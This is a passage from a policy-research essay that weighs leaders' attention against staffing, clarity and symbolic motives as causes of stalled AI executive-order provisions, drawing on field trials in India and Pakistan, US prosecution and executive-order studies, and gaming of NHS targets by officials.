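An input is the bottleneck if adding more of it, with the other inputs unchanged, would increase the number of provisions implemented. An input can be scarce without being the bottleneck. Suppose each provision needs both leadership attention and staff, and a government has enough attention for 60 provisions but enough staff for only 40. It will implement 40, and more attention will not raise that number until it hires more staff. If it hires enough staff for 70, it will implement 60, and attention becomes the bottleneck.

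The four premises could all be true in a government that runs out of staff before it runs out of leaders' attention, where leaders are ready to make rulings that nobody has time to act on. The argument therefore also needs the claim that attention runs out before anything else a provision requires.

The word "bottleneck" fits less well when inputs can replace one another. Experienced staff can draft a compromise that both agencies in a dispute accept, so a leader doesn't have to rule on it. A leader can cancel an unnecessary consultation, which saves staff time. Suppose a government implements half a provision for each unit of attention and half for each unit of staff. With 60 units of attention and 40 of staff, it implements 50 provisions, and ten more units of either input add five. Both inputs then meet the definition of a bottleneck, so it is more useful to compare what it takes to add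 a unit of each.

Most cases probably lie between these two. Staff can settle some questions without the leader, but they cannot overrule another department's minister. A leader can drop unnecessary work but cannot personally test a model for dangerous capabilities.

Attention and staff may also go to different provisions. If 60 of 150 provisions have a leader's attention and 40 have enough staff, but the two sets are unrelated, only about 16 provisions will have both. Moving the staff to provisions that already have attention would raise the number to 40 without new hiring. But according to the argument, only leaders can move staff between tasks. An agency head might therefore truthfully say that a provision stalled for lack of staff, when a decision from above could have supplied them. Researchers need to decide in advance whether to count that case as a shortage of staff or of attention,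 because the choice could change their results.

### Evidence that would separate attention from staff

Work piles up in front of a bottleneck, so where provisions wait can indicate whether attention or staff is in short supply. If attention is short, finished drafts and unresolved disputes will sit in the leader's office while the staff who prepared them move on to other work. If staff are short, the leader will rule promptly but little will follow for months. Agencies' records might show when officials asked for a decision, received it and produced the next document, but outsiders seldom see those records.

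Researchers could also look for cases where either leadership attention or resources change while the other stays the same. If a supportive leader falls ill or takes another post halfway through a budget year, most of the staff and money will probably stay in place for some months. If attention is the bottleneck, provisions that need several agencies to agree should then slow much more than those one office can finish alone. If both kinds slow equally, officials may have lost motivation, as in Halac and Prat's model, or may expect the next leader to drop the policy. A case where the president dismissed the leader for supporting the provision would be a poor test, because officials would also learn that the president no longer wants it.

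A burst of hiring under the same leader provides the opposite test. The Biden administration evidently thought agencies were short of staff, since 21 of the 150 requirements in Order 14110 concerned hiring and keeping people with AI skills. If staff were the bottleneck, agencies that hired sooner should have completed more provisions, even where nobody senior followed up. If attention was the bottleneck, the new staff should have produced more drafts and more disputes but few more completed provisions.

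The queue also predicts which provisions will stall. When a crisis cuts the leader's rulings from 20 a week to 8, provisions ranked 25th to 60th should stall while the top 24 carry on as before. A staff shortage would not normally affect provisions by rank, unless managers assign staff by the same ranking, as many probably do.

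## Evidence that attention from the top changes what agencies do

Leaders who care about a rule usually also give it staff and money, so comparing rules that leaders follow up on with rules they ignore cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of resources. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which officials hear that someone senior is watching. Two trials in South Asia did something close to that. The other evidence comes from tracking agencies over time or comparing one rule with another, which leaves more room for other explanations.

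### Farm payments in Telangana

In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began handing out cheques worth about $0.9 billion to its 5.7 million farmers. Each farmer was due roughly $55 an acre, ideally before the monsoon, in time to buy seed and fertiliser. 498 agricultural officers, each responsible for one sub-district, did most of the work. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring*, arranged for the government to tell about a quarter of these officers, chosen at random, that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers. The callers would ask whether and when the cheque had come and whether the farmer had met any corruption. The officers and their supervisors would see the results. The state's Commissioner of Agriculture told the officers this personally by video link, and a formal letter followed.

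Where officers received no such message, 83 per cent of farmers eventually got their money. The figure was 1.3 percentage points higher where officers expected farmers to be called, so about 7.8 per cent fewer farmers went without. The share of farmers paid before the monsoon rose by 2.4 points, from 69 per cent. These figures come from bank records of cashed cheques, which cover every farmer in the state and do not rely on reports from officers or farmers. Farmers without phones seem to have gained as much as the others, which suggests that officers did not favour the people who might receive a call. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

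The timing helps explain why the officers worked harder. They and their supervisors received the call centre's reports only after nearly 95 per cent of all the cheques that would be distributed had gone out. The gap between the two groups opened soon after the commissioner's announcement and did not change when the reports arrived. Officers therefore responded to the prospect of being monitored, before any superior had praised or criticised them and even though nobody had tied the results to pay or postings. This fits Halac and Prat's model, but the distribution lasted only weeks, which is too short to test the decline in effort that the model predicts.

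The trial cannot show how much the commissioner's personal involvement mattered, because the same officers also received the letter and the promise of measurement. A letter from a junior official announcing the same calls might have worked as well. The government also badly wanted the money to arrive, and Muralidharan and colleagues expect such measurement to help only where politicians have that interest.

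### Absent doctors in Punjab

The second trial, reported in *Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020), took place in Punjab, a Pakistani province of about 100 million people. Doctors there were present at only 24 per cent of rural clinics during opening hours. Inspectors were supposed to visit every clinic monthly but had recently visited only 23 per cent. The researchers worked with the provincial health department to replace the inspectors' paper forms with a smartphone app. The app recorded the time and place of each visit, required photographs of the staff present, and sent the results to a dashboard that senior health officials could see. The researchers introduced it in 18 districts chosen at random from 35.

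After six months, inspectors in districts with the app had visited 51.9 per cent of clinics in the previous month, compared with 25.5 per cent elsewhere. After a year the figures were 33.8 and 23.5 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. There was no clear evidence that the extra inspections brought more staff to work.

Callen and colleagues also tested the effect of drawing senior officials' attention to a particular clinic. If an inspector found three or more of a clinic's seven staff absent, the dashboard showed the report in red. Only the research team knew the threshold. The researchers compared clinics with three absences to clinics with two, which fell just below it. Between 11 and 25 days after the report, their own staff visited unannounced and found doctors present at 41.3 per cent of the red clinics and 23.6 per cent of the others. Officials said they looked at the dashboard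 about once a week, and people in the department thought the most likely cause of the difference was a verbal reprimand passed down to the doctor.

This study comes closest of those here to measuring leadership attention, because a senior official probably noticed a specific failure and followed up. Clinics on either side of the threshold worked under the same rules and drew on the same budget, so different resources probably don't explain the result.

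The size of the effect is very uncertain, however. The estimate rests on 130 reports from 112 clinics, and the data are compatible with a gain of about 2 to 34 percentage points. The researchers randomised which districts received the app, but not which clinics turned red, and a clinic with three staff missing may differ from one with two. Reassuringly, other cut-offs, such as one absence against two, did not produce a similar jump, although some of these checks were too weak to detect much. When the researchers included clinics further from the threshold, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also calculated the effect for 750 combinations of time windows and reported an estimate from the middle of the range.

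Attendance at the comparison clinics may also have been unusually low for some reason unrelated to the flags. Before the app arrived, doctors were present at 40.8 per cent of clinics in these districts, almost the same as the later figure for clinics flagged red, so the flagged clinics may have been at an ordinary level. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

A flag had a much larger effect where the senior official receiving it scored higher on a personality test covering traits such as conscientiousness. The experiment did not randomize personality, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that some officials follow up on the problems they see and others do not. Callen and colleagues also thank Farasat Iqbal for "championing and implementing" the project. The province later extended the system to all its districts.

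A companion paper, *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022), suggests that political interference can stop a senior official's attention from working. The researchers interviewed 34 senior health officials and 116 of their deputies. Forty per cent said that a politician had interfered in the past year when they tried to punish a member of staff. Deputies reported about six such incidents on average in the least competitive third of constituencies, against 1.4 in the most competitive third. Red flags raised doctors' attendance only in the competitive places, and even there only among doctors with no connection to the local politician. Political competition was not random either, but the pattern makes sense, because a doctor can easily ignore a reprimand if he or she knows someone who can cancel the punishment.

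The senior officials who followed up in Punjab did not rank high enough to overrule a politician. The same problem could arise with an AI provision if the official pursuing it works for one minister and the resisting agency reports to another.

### Presidents and federal prosecutors

Researchers can't randomise which issues a president cares about, so they have looked at whether officials' decisions change as presidents' interests change. They have often studied federal prosecutors. The president appoints 93 US Attorneys, each of whom runs the federal prosecutors' office in a district. US Attorneys have wide discretion and can decline a case with good evidence because it serves no substantial federal interest. No formal system reviews their individual decisions.

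Whitford and Yates (2003), in *Policy Signals and Executive Governance*, studied whether presidents' speeches in the "war on drugs" acted as signals to the officials enforcing drug laws. In *Presidential rhetoric and the public agenda* (2009), they studied the same question, starting with President Richard Nixon's 1971 declaration and covering the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Attorneys, and state and local enforcement. They concluded that a president who chooses issues and words carefully can drive policy by speaking in public.

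Presidents tend to talk about drugs when everyone else does, which makes their influence hard to isolate. Congress passed major drug laws in 1986 and 1988, at the height of presidential interest, changing the penalties as well as the mood around drugs. Newspapers also spread the message, and those in counties with close elections used more war-on-drugs language. A prosecutor who took on more drug cases in those years could have been responding to the president, the new laws or alarmed local voters.

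Speeches are also announcements, which do not count as leadership attention. If prosecutors changed course because of speeches alone, attention after the announcement would matter less than the bottleneck argument implies, at least for decisions that each office can make by itself. Prosecutors could choose different cases without another agency's agreement, so their response is poor evidence about provisions that require such agreement.

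Speeches can also have effects that a president did not ask for, because the president names a problem but local officials decide whom to investigate. Yates and Whitford (2009), in *Race in the War on Drugs*, argue that presidential rhetoric changed how agencies behaved and that the consequences fell unequally on different groups.

Boldt and Boyd (2018), in *The Political Responsiveness of Violent Crime Prosecution*, separate the president's influence more carefully from that of Congress and the local public. They compared the priorities of all three with decisions by 89 US Attorneys' offices from 1996 to 2011 on whether to pursue violent crime cases, and found that such political factors strongly influenced many of the decisions. Bevan (2015), in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness*, similarly treats attention from the government, the public and Europe as separate influences on the British bureaucracy.

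But the president also chooses the US Attorneys. An office may follow the president's priorities because its head already shared them when appointed, and would have pursued the same cases without hearing from the White House. In that case the president's influence comes from the appointment, which takes far less time than following up.

Early in the first Trump administration, Attorney General Jeff Sessions promised a tougher approach to drugs, but federal drug prosecutions fell. According to TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects federal case records, prosecutors brought federal drug charges against 8,814 people from February to June 2017, about 9 per cent fewer than the 9,687 charged in the same months of 2016. Trump had asked the remaining Obama-appointed US Attorneys to resign in March, and VICE News reported that about 90 of the 93 US Attorney posts were empty.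 Mark Osler, a former federal prosecutor, told VICE News that who runs the local office matters a great deal and that Sessions had nobody in place to push his policy.

Career prosecutors still ran the cases, but the offices lacked people whom everyone knew to speak for the Attorney General, as the bottleneck argument would predict. However, five months is a short test. Sessions did not issue his stricter charging policy until May, and many cases would have begun as investigations under Obama. Drug prosecutions had also been falling for years and were already 27.6 per cent below their level five years earlier.

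A previous Attorney General, Eric Holder, had more visible success. In August 2013 he told prosecutors to stop bringing charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence against some lower-level drug defendants. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, the share of drug cases in which prosecutors sought such a sentence fell from nearly 64 per cent in the 2013 fiscal year to just over 51 per cent in 2014. The Justice Department's *New Smart on Crime Data* also reported fewer such indictments in the 2015 fiscal year, when Holder left office. The department was describing its own initiative. Without a comparison group, some of the fall could reflect a change in the cases that reached prosecutors.

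Holder's policy was also easy to follow, because a prosecutor could comply by leaving something out of an indictment. Starting a new kind of work, as the Treasury must do to create a vulnerability clearinghouse, is harder.

Close control can also lead some of an agency's staff to leave. In *The Costs of Top-down Control*, Downey and Grunwald study whether prosecutors left because of a George W. Bush administration policy that reduced their discretion in order to make sentences more severe. They also find that senators' power to block nominees affected how political the chosen US Attorneys were, so presidents cannot freely choose who represents them. Departures matter for AI rules because agencies have few people who can test a frontier model, and some of them may leave if a minister takes over their daily judgements.

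### New people at the top

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven American agencies and looked for changes that coincided with political interventions late in Jimmy Carter's presidency and early in Ronald Reagan's. All seven agencies responded. Appointments had more influence than budget changes, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganisations.

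Studying several agencies makes it less likely that one unusual event produced the result, and many observations before and after each intervention show whether an agency's output was already rising or falling. But other things changed at the same time as the interventions. A new agency head who arrives with a new president can bring new aims, new deputies and different relations with Congress within weeks. Monthly totals cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the time the head spends following up.

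The ranking of personnel changes above funding changes matters for comparing attention with money, because one would expect the reverse if budgets had been the main constraint. But a study that looks for prompt responses may understate the value of money, since a new head can redirect existing staff at once, while it takes time to hire and train people with new money. Many of Reagan's appointees also wanted agencies to regulate less, which an agency can do by cutting inspections, without hiring anyone.

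The result also bears on how leaders should use their limited time. Wood and Waterman's findings suggest that a president would do better to spend an hour choosing a good agency head than asking about a particular rule, because the appointment would affect the agency for years without further effort from the president. This would free some of the president's attention, but the agency head would then face the same problem of limited time.

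### Two chemical safety rules

Esther Versluis, a political scientist at Maastricht University, compared how officials enforced two EU rules on chemical safety. The Seveso II directive covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. It is named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976, and most people in the field knew of it. The other rule requires suppliers to give professional users a safety data sheet, which lists a chemical's hazards and how to handle it. Few people outside the industry had heard of this rule. Officials enforced the Seveso rules much more energetically, and Versluis attributes the difference largely to the salience of the issue.

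Both rules concern chemicals and come from the same legislature, which removes some rival explanations. But officials might have enforced them differently even if the public had cared equally about both, because Seveso II applies to a limited number of large sites and requires governments to organise inspections, whereas data sheets accompany so many products that inspectors could check only a small sample. The comparison also concerns salience rather than attention from leaders, and inspectors could have known which rule's failure would make the news without a minister asking about either.

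The closest equivalent to a safety data sheet in AI rules may be the documentation that developers must supply with their models. A deficient document rarely causes visible harm on the day it is published, so few people will ask about it.

### When governments pay for what they adopt

Political interest may also work by bringing money. In 15 European countries between 1990 and 2020, each new social policy came with a larger increase in the social budget when parties gave social issues more space in their manifestos. Whether citizens named social issues among their main concerns made no clear difference. Funding therefore seems to depend more on party competition over an issue than on public concern.

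Governments provided less money per new policy when they faced a high risk of losing the next election. A government that expects to leave office has good reason to announce a policy, but less reason to pay for results that will appear under its successor. Funding also tended to be lower where more institutions could block a decision, but this result disappeared when researchers accounted for differences between countries in how long budgets take to respond.

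These findings come from a statistical comparison of countries over time, and the estimates for party interest and for blocking institutions were uncertain even in the main analysis. Spending on staff is also hard to separate from the benefits a social programme pays out. The researchers adjusted for changes in benefit levels and in the number of claimants, which helps but is unlikely to separate the two completely.

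The findings still make it hard to treat attention and resources as competing explanations. If political interest brings funding, a rule that politicians ignore may lack both, and an observer who sees only an understaffed office will blame the budget. A larger budget would help, but the office might already have had the money if someone senior had cared.

In environmental policy, none of the three political factors had a clear effect, but governments funded new policies better where more environmental organisations were active. One likely reason is that citizens notice when a family benefit is late but can seldom tell whether a factory has met its emission limit, so specialist groups have to check for them. AI safety rules are more like the environmental case, because hardly any voter could tell whether a laboratory had tested a model properly before releasing it.

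### Delivery units and quarterly reviews

Some leaders have tried to make their attention routine, so that it does not depend on memory. The best-known example is the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, which Tony Blair set up in Britain in 2001 under Michael Barber. A delivery unit is a small team at the centre of government that tracks a short list of priorities and tells the leader which are falling behind. Blair's unit tracked targets including hospital waiting times, school results, crime and railway punctuality. Blair held regular "stocktake" meetings with the ministers responsible, and the unit prepared his figures and questions.

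The design saves the prime minister's time because staff investigate delays and bring the prime minister only the disputes they cannot settle. Several of the targeted services improved, but spending on health and education also rose sharply in the same years, and officials sometimes improved the figures without improving the service. It is therefore unclear how much Blair's attention achieved by itself.

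When Blair left in 2007, his Labour successor, Gordon Brown, kept the unit but moved it to the Treasury. The coalition government that took office in 2010 wanted to look different and closed the unit, but within about two years it found that it needed something similar and created an Implementation Unit in the Cabinet Office. Boris Johnson came to the same conclusion and established another delivery unit in 2021.

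The United States put its version into law with the GPRA Modernization Act, which President Barack Obama signed in January 2011. The act requires large agencies to choose a few priority goals and name an official to lead each one. At least once a quarter, the agency's head and its chief operating officer, usually the deputy head, must review progress with that official. The director of OMB must do the same for goals that involve several agencies. A new president can choose new goals, but the reviews remain mandatory until Congress changes the law.

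A deputy head can meet the legal requirement in full without paying much attention, by chairing a quarterly review, hearing that every goal is on track and going on to the next appointment. But the law does guarantee an occasion when a leader who wants to ask questions has the right people in the room.

Such routines are popular, but evidence on how they affect results is limited. One study asked independent experts to identify US agency heads who had carried out an ambitious change of strategy and others who had tried and failed, then compared the two groups. The successful leaders pursued fewer goals and were more likely to monitor performance figures, but the two groups did not differ in whether they set up formal accountability systems. Experts may remember a leader as organised because the strategy succeeded, but the finding that successful leaders pursued fewer goals fits the earlier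 case for concentrating attention.

### How far these cases are from AI safety

Nearly all of these studies count something an agency does or spends, such as cheques cashed, doctors present or charges filed. Researchers need such counts, as do leaders who want to know whether agencies responded. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (2020) builds on an older distinction between agencies whose results outsiders can and cannot observe. It sorts more than 20,000 objectives of US federal agencies, from 2000 to 2012, by whether success depends only on the agency's own activities or also on other people and events. Paying farmers is close to the first kind, while preventing the misuse of an AI model belongs to the second, because a year without a disaster may have nothing to do with the agency's work.

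Most of the officials in these studies also knew how to do what their leaders wanted, whether that meant doctors turning up for work or prosecutors filing drug cases. An official who has to decide whether a model's cyber abilities are dangerous may not know how, even if the minister keeps asking. The Punjab trial used new technology to check on staff, but the staff were doing familiar work.

Only Versluis's comparison is mainly about safety regulation. The routines come closest to covering work across agencies, particularly the American goals that OMB reviews, but no controlled comparison shows that these reviews settle disputes which agencies would otherwise leave unresolved. The trials took place inside single departments, where the person asking had authority over the person answering. They are good evidence that officials work harder when they expect a superior to notice. They do not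 test the other part of the bottleneck argument, about leaders' rulings on disputes between agencies that do not answer to each other.

A leader can quickly check whether agencies have published their AI inventories. The quality of a model test is much harder to judge, and a leader who asks only whether the test took place could get a yes from an agency that barely tested the model.

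## Evidence for other causes: staff, clarity and empty announcements

Even a leader who asks the right questions may get little from an agency that has too few staff or does not understand its instructions. Some leaders sign orders they never intend to follow up on. A leader's attention can also do harm.

### Too few staff

Before a US agency can publish an important regulation, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB, reviews the draft. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, examined more than 22,000 regulations that OIRA reviewed. Politics influenced how long the reviews took, but they also took longer when OIRA was short of staff and overworked. These shortages made it harder for the president to speed up priority rules, even though many people regard OIRA as the president's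 political instrument.

Staff shortages that can delay the president's priority rules in an office this close to the president can presumably also delay an AI provision in the Treasury. But calling a rule a priority takes little of a president's time, so the finding does not show what would have happened if someone senior had asked about each late review. Slow reviews can also be deliberate, since a president who wants fewer regulations may leave the office short-staffed and be content with the delay.

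GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* found that reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011 and then became significantly longer. Not all insiders blame staffing for delays. When OIRA had an acting head and a skeleton staff during the Biden administration, Ricky Revesz, a law professor who later ran the office, said it was not slowing rules down. Jim Tozzi, who helped to set OIRA up, recalled that an acting head had run it for the whole of George H. W. Bush's presidency and that the government had worked well (E&E News' *Staffing, leadership concerns bedevil OMB* quotes both). Two people's impressions are weak evidence compared with 22,000 reviews, but they suggest that an office can manage without a permanent head. However, an acting head is still in charge, and CAISSI had no head at all in November 2026.

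Agencies also differ in capacity by more than people often assume, according to new measures in Bednar (2025). An order like 14110, which relied on dozens of agencies, could therefore succeed in one agency and stall in another, even with the same wording and the same president backing it.

Overload can be worse at lower levels of government. In *The Political Economy of Bureaucratic Overload*, Dasgupta and Kapur (2020) surveyed local rural development officials across India and used diaries to measure how they spent their days. Officials with fewer resources ran development programmes less well, plausibly because they had too little time to manage them.

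That is a correlation, and poorly resourced offices may also be in places that are harder to govern. A randomised trial in two Indian states comes closer to showing cause. India's rural jobs scheme pays households for manual labour, and the law gives officials eight days to process each attendance register. The government's website already reported every delayed register, but a typical subdistrict manager had to go through hundreds of web pages to see them all. Dodge, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *From Delay to PayDay*, put the same data on one screen in an app called PayDash, with a button for calling the subordinate responsible. They randomly divided 73 districts into four groups, giving the app to district supervisors only, to the subdistrict managers below them only, to both, or to neither.

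*Overburdened bureaucrats, not corruption, are delaying public benefits in India* (VoxDev, 2026) reports that the app cut the share of late registers by 9 percentage points, or 23 per cent, and the average processing time by 1.4 days. The gains were statistically indistinguishable whichever level received the app. If managers had been delaying payments on purpose, giving the app only to them should have achieved little. Most supervisors reported using it to share information with subordinates rather than to monitor them. Processing times improved most where managers were responsible for the most village clusters.

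PayDash is evidence against the idea that officials mainly need monitoring, an idea the Telangana and Punjab trials might seem to support. It is less clearly evidence against the importance of attention, because the app worked by making it easy for a manager to notice a stuck payment and call someone about it. The attention in short supply was that of managers several levels below any minister.

### When a shortage of staff is really neglect

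Leaders decide where many staff go, so an understaffed office may be one that no leader cares about. Evidence from India partly supports this. Dasgupta and Kapur found fewer resources in places where it was less clear which politician was responsible for implementation, and they emphasise that politicians had little to gain electorally from investing in local offices. Gulzar and Pasquale (2017), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*, compared nearly half a million villages and found that the jobs scheme worked substantially better where officials answered to one politician instead of several. Politicians who share responsibility also share the credit, so they have less reason to push for results.

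Sometimes a leader cares a great deal about a project and still cannot supply what it needs. The border wall was a high priority for Trump, who ordered it in his first month as president in 2017. Construction did not begin for another two years, and his first administration built only about 50 miles of new barriers, because it lacked the money. Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, gives this example in an interview with the Niskanen Center.

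A president's appointments can also depend on other people. Presidents have usually waited for the Senate to confirm their OMB director before naming a head for OIRA. Yale Journal on Regulation's *When Might President Trump Nominate an OIRA Administrator?* (2025) reports that it took 419 days to confirm Biden's first OMB director, which held up the choice for OIRA. In Trump's second term the Senate confirmed the director 17 days after the inauguration, but about a hundred days later Trump still had not nominated anyone for OIRA. The wait for the Senate can explain part of Biden's delay, but Trump could have made a nomination at any time after his director was confirmed.

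A minister can create ten posts for model testers in a week, but few people have the skills to test frontier models, and AI companies want to hire them as well. Moving a tester from another safety task fills a post but leaves that task short of staff.

The claim that leaders control staffing also can't be tested if its defenders apply it to every shortage, because they can always say that a more attentive leader would have found the people. A fair rule would be to blame inattention only if a leader had the power to move suitable people or money in time and did not use it. By that rule, the border wall's problem was a lack of money rather than inattention. The Treasury's vulnerability clearinghouse is harder to classify. Order 14409 allowed 30 days to form it, far less time than it takes to get new money from Congress, so the Treasury could have met the deadline only with existing staff and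 funds. A researcher would have to find out whether it could have spared them.

### Vague or disputed instructions

Some provisions stall because their requirements are unclear to officials. Matland's (1995) widely used scheme sorts policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause. Each combination of ambiguity and conflict makes a different factor decisive. Matland wanted to reconcile research that starts from what lawmakers intended with research that starts from what local officials do. The last column of the table applies the scheme to leaders' follow-up.

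| Type of implementation | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mainly decides the outcome | What a leader's follow-up could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Little, once the staff and money are in place |
| Political | Low | High | Power | A great deal, by overruling those who refuse |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions and who takes part | Little; pressure for quick results may discourage trying things out |
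| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of rival coalitions on the ground | A decision on what the rule means, if the leader will make one |

The yearly inventory of AI uses is a fairly precise provision. Officials may argue about what counts as AI, but they know what an inventory looks like and when it is due, and one agency's list takes nothing from another agency. That makes the provision administrative in Matland's scheme, which predicts that agencies with enough staff to find and list their AI systems will publish and the others will not. If well-staffed agencies failed to publish until a leader asked, that would favor the attention argument over Matland's in a case his scheme is meant to explain.

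The term "covered frontier model" in Order 14409 is at the other extreme because the order doesn't define it. Some officials may want a broad definition so that they can examine more models, while developers may want a narrow one to avoid a wait before release. Because the provision combines high ambiguity with some conflict, it falls under what Matland calls symbolic implementation. Such a provision can still have effects, but they depend heavily on who has the most power where the decisions are made.

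A provision can also change type. Once officials define a vague term, each developer can work out which of its models are covered, and companies that were relaxed about the term may start to object. The provision then becomes political, and the president's willingness to overrule objectors matters more. Drafters sometimes leave a term vague to postpone such a dispute. Because provisions can change type, and because two researchers could easily disagree about how much conflict a rule involves, the scheme is more useful for suggesting which kind of help a provision needs now than for predicting results.

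In principle, a leader can clear up an ambiguity quickly, which would make clarity another product of attention. That works when the meaning is a matter of choice, such as which agency leads. It works less well when nobody yet knows the answer. A president can declare that a model is covered once it passes a certain hacking test, but can't settle whether the test identifies dangerous models, because that is a technical question.

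### What wording can do by itself

Studies of executive orders have measured how much wording matters. Kennedy (2014), in *'Do This! Do That!' and Nothing Will Happen*, traced how ten agencies responded to presidential orders, counting an agency as responding if it published a final regulation that cited the order as part of its authority.

From 1989 to 2011, the chance that an order would get such a response was slightly under 2.5 per cent. The chance rose to about 8.5 per cent if the order named the agency and to about 35 per cent if it asked for a formal rule. An order that did both had a predicted response rate of just over 67 per cent.

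The lowest figure understates the share of orders that agencies carry out. Many orders need no regulation, such as those that create a temporary advisory committee, and Kennedy's measure counts those as failures even when the committee meets. The measure would also miss most of what the AI orders ask for. An agency that appointed a chief AI officer, published its inventory and tested its systems carefully, but issued no regulation, would count as not having responded. The 67 per cent figure is more informative because it covers orders that asked a named agency for a rule, though even then about a third of the expected rules did not appear.

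Drafters decide whether to name an agency and specify a product before the president signs, and these choices take no follow-up. If wording caused the whole rise from 2.5 to 67 per cent, its effect would be far larger than most of those researchers have found for attention. But a White House that writes a specific order probably wants the result more than one that writes a vague order, and may also ask about it more often. Comparing orders by their wording therefore cannot separate the effect of wording from that of attention.

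Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, studied 103 orders from 1988 to 2004, again using final rules to measure agencies' responses. Agencies were more likely to respond if an order was more specific or if they had the capacity to comply. Whether the White House drafted an order centrally or involved the agency made little difference by itself, but agencies with more legal protection from presidential control responded less to orders written without them. Agencies may understand an order better, and find it harder to disown, if they helped to write it.

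Who led an agency also mattered. In Kennedy's data, agencies responded less when their head's views were further from the president's, while an agency's general political leaning had no significant effect. This fits the argument that officials respond to people who speak for the president, since a like-minded head can press for an order without the president having to ask. But agencies with a larger share of political appointees also responded less, which fits the argument badly because they had more people who owed their jobs to the president. Kennedy suggests that such agencies may be less competent, but did not test this. Wood and Waterman's finding that appointments changed what agencies did concerned mainly the people at the top, so both results can be true. A president may gain from choosing the head of an agency carefully but lose by filling the posts below with loyalists.

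### Orders written for the announcement

Presidents have reasons to sign weak orders anyway. In *False Front*, Lowande (2024) argues that presidents often act alone to claim credit, because voters expect them to solve problems that only Congress could solve. The signing produces news coverage, and interest group leaders can show their members that they got something. Few people later check whether anything changed, and Lowande points out that even experts often cannot tell what effect a policy had.

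Lowande judges an order by its text. Trump's order creating the 1776 Commission, a panel on the teaching of American history, is at one extreme. It was long and rhetorical, cited no statute and asked only for information, and it led to an unsigned report of about 30 pages. Trump's first-term tariff proclamations on China are at the other extreme. They were short, cited a law from the 1970s and stated the change in policy directly. Lowande told the Niskanen Center that about one in four domestic orders were more like the commission order, and that the rest changed something the government does, although sometimes only a routine matter.

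These proportions describe how presidents write orders. They are weak evidence of how agencies respond, because an order that looks serious can still fail. When asked what share of executive actions agencies carry out, Lowande replied that he could not say. He wants to work that out next.

A president who signs an order just for the announcement has no motive to follow it up, as Weaver's point about credit suggested. Lowande finds that presidents' actions are more symbolic as an election approaches and more substantive in the weeks between an election and the end of their term. Departing presidents have no more time each day than before, but they have less need to impress voters, so the change points to motive rather than time as the cause.

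But Lowande also supports the attention argument. He calls the president "a decision-making bottleneck", with a couple of hundred people in the White House trying to direct some three million federal employees in about 200 organisations. If a president signs 200 orders on the first day, the staff will need a long time to concentrate on even a dozen of them. Presidents may sign more orders than they can follow up because they are rewarded for signing. If so, weak motives to follow up and scarce time together cause the shortage of attention.

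Order 14110 gave named bodies specific tasks and set deadlines for most of them, so judging by its text, it was not an empty announcement. Order 14409 is more mixed, with firm deadlines for cyber defence but only voluntary reviews of models. The September accord had a signing ceremony and famous guests, like Lowande's symbolic cases, but it also commits companies to specific steps, such as hiring an external auditor.

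### When attention does damage

Leaders can also follow up energetically and make things worse. In the 2000s the British government set targets for the English health service, including the waiting times that Blair's Delivery Unit tracked, and put heavy pressure on managers who missed them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) described the system as targets combined with "an element of terror". The system succeeded by one important measure, and the writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in LSE's account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that it worked by concentrating managers' efforts on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily".

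Hospitals and ambulance services also learned to meet targets without serving patients better. The government wanted hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, so some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Ambulance services had eight minutes to reach the most urgent cases, and they reported a suspiciously large number of arrivals just under eight minutes.

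A leader who receives a good performance figure cannot easily tell what lies behind it. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood list four possibilities. The service may be good throughout, or good where it is measured and poor elsewhere. Staff may have met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or altered the data. Bevan and Hood also divide measures into "dials", such as waiting times, which can be read directly, and "tin openers", such as death rates, which at best show where to look more closely. Much of clinical care has no usable data.

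For AI rules, the yearly inventory can be read as a direct measure of performance. The number of AI failures an agency reports only shows where to investigate, since a high number may mean either unsafe systems or honest staff. The quality of model tests, like that of clinical care, cannot yet be measured reliably.

Gaming shows that a leader can change officials' behaviour without increasing implementation. It does not show that attention is weak, because managers would not have kept ambulances waiting if nobody had been looking at the figures.

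Reporting to superiors can also take time away from the work itself. Indian school officials interviewed in The Caravan's *The Post-Office State* hurried to collect the information their superiors wanted, such as attendance and midday meals, and so spent less time in classrooms. One officer in Andhra Pradesh admitted not knowing what happened to the forms afterwards.

Officials may carry out an order faithfully and still overload the office that handles the resulting work. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut in 2012, President Obama took 23 actions on guns within a month. One of them required federal police to request a trace for every firearm they recovered. Previously, the investigating officer had decided whether to request one. A single centre in West Virginia handles these requests, and it searches paper and microfilm records because the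 law forbids it to build a database of gun owners. According to Lowande, the wait for a trace rose from 5–7 days to more than two weeks. He thinks the country would probably have been better off without the order.

The same can happen to a whole agency. After the attacks of September 2001, the government moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles floods and hurricanes, into a new Department of Homeland Security created mainly to prevent terrorism. Many critics partly blamed that change for the slow federal response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, although state and local authorities also made serious mistakes. An evaluation of counter-terrorism work alone would have missed any resulting decline in disaster response.

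## A United States test: rules for the government's own use of AI

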